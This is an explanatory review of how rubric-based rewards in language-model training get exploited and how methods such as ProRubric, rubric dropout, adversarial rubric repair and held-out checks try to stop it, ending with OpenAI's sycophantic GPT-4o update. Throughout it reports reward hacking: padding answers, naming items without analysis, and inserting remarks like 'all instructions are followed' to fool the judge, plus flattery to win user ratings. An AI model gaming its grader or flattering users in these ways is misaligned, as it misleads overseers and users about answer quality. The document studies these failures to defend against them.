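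### Groups and failure clauses

The paper's fix, ProRubric, has a language model sort each checklist's items into two to five groups before training and rewrite each group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail the whole group whatever else it contains. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

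One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned the prompt's 32 criteria into four groups, covering emergency care (59 points), possible causes (118), tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. But the groups' points are still added together, so an answer that fails only that group gets 174 out of 233, or 0.75. An answer also fails the communication group if it ends without summarizing the key safety message, which seems likely to encourage longer answers.

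### Testing the reward before training

If additive scoring rewards the wrong things, the problem should show up before any model trains on it. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward. The table shows these changes in points on a 100-point scale. "Grouped" scoring uses the original criteria word for word but adds the instruction that all criteria in a group must hold.

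| Edit | Additive | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Since a harmless paraphrase moves the reward by about a point, changes of that size mean little. Additive scoring raised the reward a lot for naming an item and barely lowered it for deleting the most important advice, so an answer could do both and still gain overall. Grouping removed the reward for naming things. Only ProRubric penalized the needless test much, because no original criterion forbade it.

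Even with ProRubric, deleting the key advice from an answer lowered its score surprisingly little. The formula suggests this is because an answer that already fails a group can't lose any more points there.

### Changing one thing at a time

The researchers then trained the 4B model with several variants of the reward, three times each.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
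| Additive | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Additive, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Additive, with critical items weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Original items, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original items, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |

The lower limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. At 6,800 characters, they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show that length is harmless.

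**Weights.** Tripling the weight of critical items and giving formatting and duplicate items no weight didn't help either.

Another model learned by copying answers released with the same collection of rubrics. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's, so the data alone don't make answers worse. This result also somewhat weakens the case for ProRubric, since plain copying did much better on the physicians' criteria. But copying hurt other abilities more than ProRubric did, and it lowered a larger model's score on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond by 12 points.

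The finished models ranked nearly the same when a different judge graded them. But all the policies were trained against the same judge, Doubao-mini, so the study doesn't show how much a better training judge would have reduced the fall. A better training judge did reduce it for Mahmoud and colleagues.

Additive training with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model kept appropriateness at 49.3 but raised coverage only to 28.4. ProRubric with a milder penalty reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, a better balance than either method achieved alone.

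Grouping the original items without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This is good evidence that how the scores are combined matters, but weaker evidence for conjunctive scoring in particular. Partial credit worked as well as ProRubric, and so did a single overall score guided by the whole list, which was the best method for Gunjal and colleagues. The paper therefore doesn't claim that strict conjunction is better. None of the successful variants scores each small item separately and adds up the results.

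### Missing items or bad arithmetic?

Conjunctive scoring depends only on the listed items, so it wouldn't catch the unlisted ibuprofen advice either. Failure clauses can cover such a fault, but only by adding new content to the list. ProRubric therefore partly repairs omissions, so the results for the original items better isolate the effect of how items are added up.

A further experiment lets us compare the two explanations. The researchers added one general item to every list, which required an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With additive scoring, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. Adding it to ProRubric raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1. Both the missing content and the arithmetic seem to matter, but fixing both still left the policy 11 points below the untrained model. The comparison somewhat overstates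 the new item's benefit, because the item covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Ryu and colleagues gained much less when they added two general items to their additive rubrics.

ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model's, because extra material can still earn points in another group. When two judges compared these answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred ProRubric's, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model's.

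### Where the pattern did not hold

The study also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing. The table shows how often judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the additively trained one, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

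Both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model in writing and leaned toward it in dialogue, but they flatly disagreed in science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's science answers even though, in a separate check, it found redundant material in almost all of them. It apparently gave more weight to their completeness than to their extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not.

The researchers' explanation is that medical rubrics give points for naming an item without analyzing it. Doing so earned 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue, 1.3 in writing and none in science, where criteria often require a derivation. But the writing rubrics also gave 18.9 points for adding unrequested material, and the writing still improved. The researchers don't explain why. Grouping the original criteria also recovered little in science, so the case against additive scoring is strongest in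 medicine.

### The cost of all-or-nothing scoring

The original fever reply gave the urgent advice but didn't ask the baby's age. With additive scoring on the longer list, it scores 0.54, or 0.33 if it also recommends aspirin. With the two groups above, both versions score zero, so training on those scores wouldn't favor the safer one.

Larger groups of items make this problem worse. If a policy meets each of ten items 80% of the time, it meets all ten only about 11% of the time. When the researchers put the whole checklist into one group, all the answers got the same reward in 63% to 66% of the sampled sets, so the policy learned nothing from those sets. Bansal and colleagues had the same difficulty with a pass-or-fail reward. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes a choice between sparse rewards and partial scores, which are ambiguous because answers with different faults can get the same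 score.

Partial credit can also hold a policy back. Shang and colleagues analyze why in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). In the simplest version of their model, the push toward an answer is

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose 30% of a policy's answers meet one of two requirements and earn a reward of 0.5, 1% meet both and earn 1, and the rest earn nothing. The average reward is 0.16. Training pushes the policy toward each kind of answer by that kind's share of answers times the amount its reward exceeds the average. The push is 0.3 × 0.34, or 0.102, for answers that meet one requirement, and 0.01 × 0.84, or about 0.008, for answers that meet both. The policy therefore moves mainly toward answers that meet one requirement and can stay there for a long time. If those answers earned nothing, the policy would move toward answers that meet both.

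Shang and colleagues then trained a small model to follow pairs of instructions. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the model sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but learned both with all-or-nothing rewards. When the two were about equally easy, both methods usually worked. In some cases, the all-or-nothing reward failed and partial credit succeeded.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) compared training with partial credit and training with all-or-nothing rewards on longer lists of instructions. The share of answers that met every criterion rose from 51.4% before training to 53.6% with partial credit and 58.1% with all-or-nothing rewards. This measure favors all-or-nothing training because it also gives no partial credit. Even so, partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4% against 56.4%).

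A compromise is to reduce an item's credit when something it depends on is missing. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a model map these dependencies before training. For example, advice on what to tell the doctor is of little use if the reply never tells the parent to call. The share of credit that such an item keeps is

P + (1 − P) × λ

where P is the estimated probability that the answer meets the earlier requirement, and λ is 0.2 for a strong dependency and 0.6 for a weak one. If P is 0.3 and the dependency is strong, the item keeps 44% of its credit. Strict gating would cancel all of it, so a single mistaken verdict on the earlier requirement could wipe out several items that the answer really met.

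This softer rule averaged 72.6 across three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for additive scoring and 64.0 for strict gating. Randomly chosen dependencies didn't help, so the gain depended on finding real ones. These scores come from rubrics and could miss the kind of decline that the consensus criteria revealed. However, annotators who didn't know which method had produced an answer also preferred the softer rule's answers in 72.9% of the comparisons that had a winner. Lv and colleagues note that their method can't recover a criterion the rubric omits.

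## Can a changing list, or a grader without one, catch what a fixed list omits?

An answer earns no points for a quality that no criterion mentions, however the grader adds them up. Developers can change the list during training, so that the policy has no fixed target to exploit, or they can keep some of the judging outside the list. A person or a model must still notice a gap before it can be filled, and the methods differ mainly in who or what notices it.

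### Hiding part of the list

*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, changes the list at random, so no one has to notice a gap. At each training step, a program leaves a new random share of a prompt's criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three. All the answers to that prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Dropout comes from neural network training, where switching off random units keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Shan and Shao likewise describe exploiting a rubric as a kind of overfitting. For example, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary may satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the summary contains. With dropout, that item is left out of some training steps, so the summary doesn't always earn a reward.

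Suppose an answer is some number of points ahead of its group's average. If the program hides each item with probability f, then over many draws

average lead = (1 − f) × lead on the full list

variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of the squared leads on each item

Two answers can both be 9 points ahead, one because of a single 9-point item and the other because of three 3-point items. With half the items hidden, both lead by 4.5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 4.5 for the first and 2.6 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal in favor of the answer that is better in several ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

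The first formula also shows why dropout can't add a missing item. If no criterion mentions ibuprofen, good advice about it gives an answer no lead on the full list or on any random part of the list.

To test the method, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much both graded Qwen3-8B's answers to other prompts, using lists not used in training. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score in medicine peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's scores.

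| | No dropout | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average for steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, best score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, average for steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, fall from the best score by step 600 | 21.5 | 18.0 | 16.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best scores, but it slowed the decline. With half the items hidden, the science score still fell about three-quarters as far as it did without dropout. In medicine, hiding 60% of the items did slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining items covered too little.

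The small gain in medicine could be chance, since the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. When they repeated a medical run, with a 4B model and half the items hidden, the late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science gain is harder to attribute to chance because it is larger and appeared at all three model sizes.

Many rubrics also have two items that reward the same behavior. If the program hides half the items at random, it hides both only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise at least one still rewards that behavior. Hiding similar items together raised the 8B model's late scores by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

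Both judges used the same lists, so the gap between their scores comes from judge error. Dropout might still indirectly improve unlisted qualities. Late in the science run without dropout, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit. Rewarding such templates less could leave more room for useful content. But the paper's quality scores all come from lists, so they don't measure whether unlisted qualities improved.

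### Penalties for tricks that people have seen

Developers can also read the answers, spot a trick and add an item to catch it. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF*, the policy learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving credit. The researchers, most of them at Meta, added two items to every list. One checks that the answer has no oddities, such as a very wordy self-evaluation, and the other checks that it is complete, with no cut-off last sentence.

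The researchers used all-or-nothing scoring, so an answer that failed either of these items lost its whole reward. On an additive list of 20 equal items, an answer that failed one would have lost only a twentieth. The researchers report that the two items fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that the odd remarks and overlong answers returned when they removed the items. They give examples but no counts, so we can't tell how rare the tricks became.

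Huang and colleagues had a similar problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trick as including a sentence like "The following advice is the most relevant", which often leads the judge to rate the advice as relevant.

A penalty like this takes little work to add and works well against faults people can describe. Like the failure clauses in ProRubric, it adds new content to the list, so it can repair an omission. But someone has to notice the trick first, and self-praise is unusually easy to notice. A reader without medical training would probably miss a wrong age limit for ibuprofen, because the sentence looks like any other.

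### New items from new answers

If a model writes the new items, nobody has to read thousands of answers. *CARE* (2026) calls fresh human feedback costly and slow, and recommends updating the rubric as new exploits appear. It distinguishes flawed items, which need rewriting, from gaps in coverage, which need new items. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, updates like these can keep a proxy useful if they are made before the policy has done much damage.

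Rezaei and colleagues look for gaps in the rubric by comparing answers. For each prompt, they pair eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control model, which is either the starting model or the policy's previous version. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria, usually about eight after removing duplicates. The policy's answers are then scored on the old and new criteria together.

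One of their examples is the question of how to test for carbon dioxide. An answer earns 9 points for stating that limewater turns milky. Another answer that adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid also earns 9. A model given both answers can detect the extra remark and propose an item about staying on topic.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of list. The table shows how often a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's.

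| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Human-written, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Human-written, plus items from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Human-written, plus items from comparisons with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
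| Human-written, plus items from comparisons with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The third row shows the general requirements that Viswanathan and colleagues added after their policy began writing overviews. The new items from comparisons did better than these requirements on all three measures, but the first column greatly overstates the gain. After the adjustment for length, training on human-written lists alone gained nothing over the starting model, and the items from comparisons added only 2 to 4 points.

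Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from missing items. Suppose that true quality is the weighted sum of some listed and some unlisted criteria. Then

error in the direction of training ≤ a factor that depends on the policy × total weight of the unlisted criteria

Adding a correct item with the correct weight lowers this limit. The researchers say that their method moves toward the full set of true criteria but doesn't recover it. The result also assumes that quality is additive, which the medical experiments with grouped criteria give some reason to doubt.

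The method can only find differences between two answers. If both recommend ibuprofen without an age limit, nothing prompts a new item. If neither says what to do when the baby has a seizure, o3-mini can't add that either, because it is instructed not to introduce criteria from its own knowledge, which keeps the new items tied to what the policy does. Using the previous version as the control could also hide faults that grow slowly, since two versions one step apart will be almost equally bad. Using the starting model instead makes such faults easier to see.

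*DR Tulu* compares a group of answers at once. A model takes the question, the policy's answers, the sources retrieved for them and the current list as input. It writes positive items for useful points that some answers contain, and negative items for bad behavior. For instance, a negative item can penalize a policy for raising its citation score by copying passages word for word from its sources.

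To keep the list short, a program then removes the items on which all the answers score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. An item that every answer fails gives the policy no training signal at that step. But the program also removes items that every answer currently passes. If one of those items penalized recommending aspirin, nothing would discourage the policy from recommending it again until a model wrote the item again. A set of initial items stays on the list throughout training, which reduces this risk.

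Updating the list raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over using the initial items alone, and the advantage grew as training went on. This is a modest part of the benefit from reinforcement learning, which raised the finished model's average on four benchmarks by 11.7 points.

### Testing the list before training

Developers can also improve a list before the policy ever trains on it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the list most needs to be right about the very best answers. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by

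e^(score ÷ β)

where scores run from 0 to 1 and a smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point. With β at 0.1, an answer scoring 1 gains about 148 times as much probability, relative to where it started, as an answer scoring 0.5. Confusing a mediocre answer with a poor one therefore does little harm, but confusing an excellent answer with a flawed one that also scores highly does a lot.

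Researchers collected strong answers from other models and scored them with the current list. They had GPT-4.1 identify how the top two differed and revise the list, then repeated the process. Two good answers to one medical prompt had tied under the earlier list. The revised list required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the answers mentioned it.

In medicine, the policy trained with the refined lists beat a stronger model in 34.4% of comparisons, up from 21.7% with the initial lists. Policies trained on the initial lists peaked early and then declined quickly. Those trained on the refined lists also declined, but much later. One reason may be that the refined lists were still poor at telling good answers apart. They matched GPT-4.1's preference between two good answers only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% for the initial lists, counting ties as errors.

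The answers from other models are also limited because, like the flawed answers behind Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists, they came from models that had never trained on the list and had no incentive to exploit it.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model try to exploit the list. This attacker writes an answer that should pass every item but fail the task, and explains what is wrong with it. If a judge gives the answer full marks, a second judge, which can't see the list, decides whether the fault is real and serious. A repairer then revises the list. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that it preserves the other valid items. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without a revision.

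In one example, the list checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. The attacker names Paris but places it in Asia, so the repairer adds an item on geography.

To measure the quality of the lists, the researchers used pairs of answers where one was known to be better.

| How a model made the list | Share of pairs scored correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrote it from the question alone | 70.1% |
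| Also described possible faults, without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| Also wrote answers, but without deliberate faults | 72.8% |
| Refined it with the *Chasing the Tail* method | 74.0% |
| Full method, with deliberately faulty answers | 77.1% |

The second row is relevant to the suggestion from the fault-tree research that graders write down what else could be wrong. For a model, describing possible faults helped much less than writing a bad answer and confirming that it passed. The final lists were hardly longer than the originals, so the improvement came mostly from better items.

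The repaired lists also worked better in training. They raised a 7B model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 28.9% to 33.6%, while lists written from the question alone raised it to 30.2%. On HealthBench's hard cases, the model's average across five areas rose from 28.9% to 32.2% with the repaired lists and to 29.6% with the question-only lists. The method did not use HealthBench's physician-written criteria.

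Yang and colleagues take the leveling-off of accuracy after a few rounds as evidence that the list has become robust, but it may also mean that the attacker can't find the remaining weaknesses. The attacker gets at most seven rounds per prompt and works on each prompt separately, whereas the policy writes about 48,000 answers in training and can apply a trick it learns on one prompt to the others.

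### Clearer items that ask for the same thing

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises existing items instead of adding new ones. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy's answer contained no such question, only a remark that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit.

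To see how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for an item and had a model delete the content the item required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

In *MetaRubric*, the judge gives each item three scores from 0 to 1, based on whether the answer satisfies the item, contains the required content and has support for its claims. The item's final score is the lowest of the three, so scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 earn 0.2. After each stage of training, a model uses the policy's answers to find and reword vague items. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

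A revision takes effect only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel on held-out answers and a reviewer confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. The first condition guards against the result Han and Kim found, where clearer wording made judges agree with one another but not with human experts. The second keeps the list from drifting toward whatever the policy already does. Because each requirement must stay the same, *MetaRubric* can correct judge errors but can't add a requirement that the list omits.

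On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with known answers, *MetaRubric* was 6 to 20 points more accurate than ordinary training, depending on the model. But the best of three other optimization procedures came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of it for every model. Because these gaps are small and the researchers ran each setting only once, most of the gain may not depend on revising the rubric.

Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh copy of one model on the finished list. Its accuracy score on HealthBench's hard cases rose only from 8.8 to 9.0, while the full method had reached 13.0 and ordinary training 10.6. They suggest that the order of the revisions matters, since a list adapted to the mistakes a model makes late in training may not suit a model that is still making early ones. If so, developers can't assume that a list refined during one training run will be better for the next.

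### Does the writer share the policy's blind spots?

A model that writes criteria may lack the same knowledge that the policy lacks. *DR Tulu* offers a partial test. The researchers replaced GPT-4.1 as the writer and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge with Qwen3-8B, the model the policy had started from. After 1,000 steps, the average benchmark score had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 points with the GPT models. So a writer doesn't have to be stronger than the policy to be useful.

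This is plausible because checking an answer can be easier than writing one. A model that carelessly recommends ibuprofen may still recognize the mistake when it looks for errors. The list writer in *DR Tulu* could also compare several answers, and the initial lists drew on web searches. In a separate test with fixed lists, training with lists written after a search led to a higher average score (56.7) than training with lists written from the model's own knowledge (55.6). Training with one general rubric for all questions led to a score of 54.8, about the same as no further training. Giving the list writer outside information seems to help, though the differences are small.

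But the test can't rule out shared blind spots, because the benchmarks also use rubrics and can't reveal a fault that those rubrics omit too. The problem is more obvious in *Chasing the Tail*, where GPT-4.1 both wrote the lists and judged which policy won. The researchers used one model for both tasks to separate the quality of the lists from differences in taste between graders. But if GPT-4.1 doesn't recognize a fault, it will neither add an item for it nor mark an answer down for it in the final comparison.

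The same concern applies to *Rubric Armor*, where one model acts as attacker, second judge, repairer and reviewer. The attacker will never try a fault that this model rates as good advice. If the second judge is wrong about a fault, the repairer can write the mistake into the list. Using different models for these roles, or having a physician check a sample of the attacks, would make shared errors less likely.

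### Keeping a check outside the list

Developers can keep some judgments out of the reward. Of these, held-out criteria, which graders use only for testing, require the fewest resources. They work best when they measure something different from the training list. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a developer who held out only the criteria written for individual conversations would have missed the fall in scores on the physicians' consensus criteria. The early-stopping signal that Mahmoud and colleagues describe has a similar weakness because it depends on the training rubric.

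A comparison of whole answers can cover qualities that nobody listed. Using such comparisons, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges who preferred their trained medical policy when judging with the rubric usually preferred the untrained model when judging without it. Models can make these comparisons inexpensively, but the result can depend on which model judges, as it did for the science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

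Experts are more convincing judges but cost far more. For the research plans that Goel and colleagues studied, 300 comparisons at 45 minutes each come to 225 hours of expert time. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, but all three agreed on only 33 of the 100 pairs. If each expert had simply picked the trained model's plan with a probability of 70%, regardless of what the plans said, all three would have agreed on about

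0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37%

of the pairs. The experts' verdicts are therefore good evidence that one model was better on average, but weak evidence about any particular plan. This suggests using open judgments to compare two versions of a policy rather than to reward single answers.

A check also stops being independent once developers train on it. Even repeatedly choosing the version of the policy with the best held-out score gradually fits the policy to that score.

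Unlike scores and comparisons, open comments let a grader name a fault that nobody had thought of, which developers can then turn into a criterion. Bansal and colleagues built their search rubric this way, from experts' explanations. But comments are hard to combine and easy to overrule when every number looks good.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

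By that account, the update did well on the company's standard evaluations, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. OpenAI also had experienced testers talk with the model before release, and some said its behavior felt slightly off. None of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy, so no score supported their concern. OpenAI chose to trust the evaluations and the users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

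The release evaluations were like a checklist that omitted sycophancy, and the testers provided a check outside that list. But judgments made without a list may also have helped cause the problem. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often like answers that agree with them, so a policy can learn to earn a thumbs-up through flattery, much as it can learn to please a judge that uses a rubric.

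The testers' comments were also vague. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified sycophancy in the hands-on testing. A comment that the model seems "slightly off" can't go straight into a rubric, but it could have prompted a closer look at, say, a few hundred conversations in which the user is plainly wrong. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell how many good releases it would have delayed by acting on every such comment. It has since said that it will let such concerns block a release even when the measurements look good.
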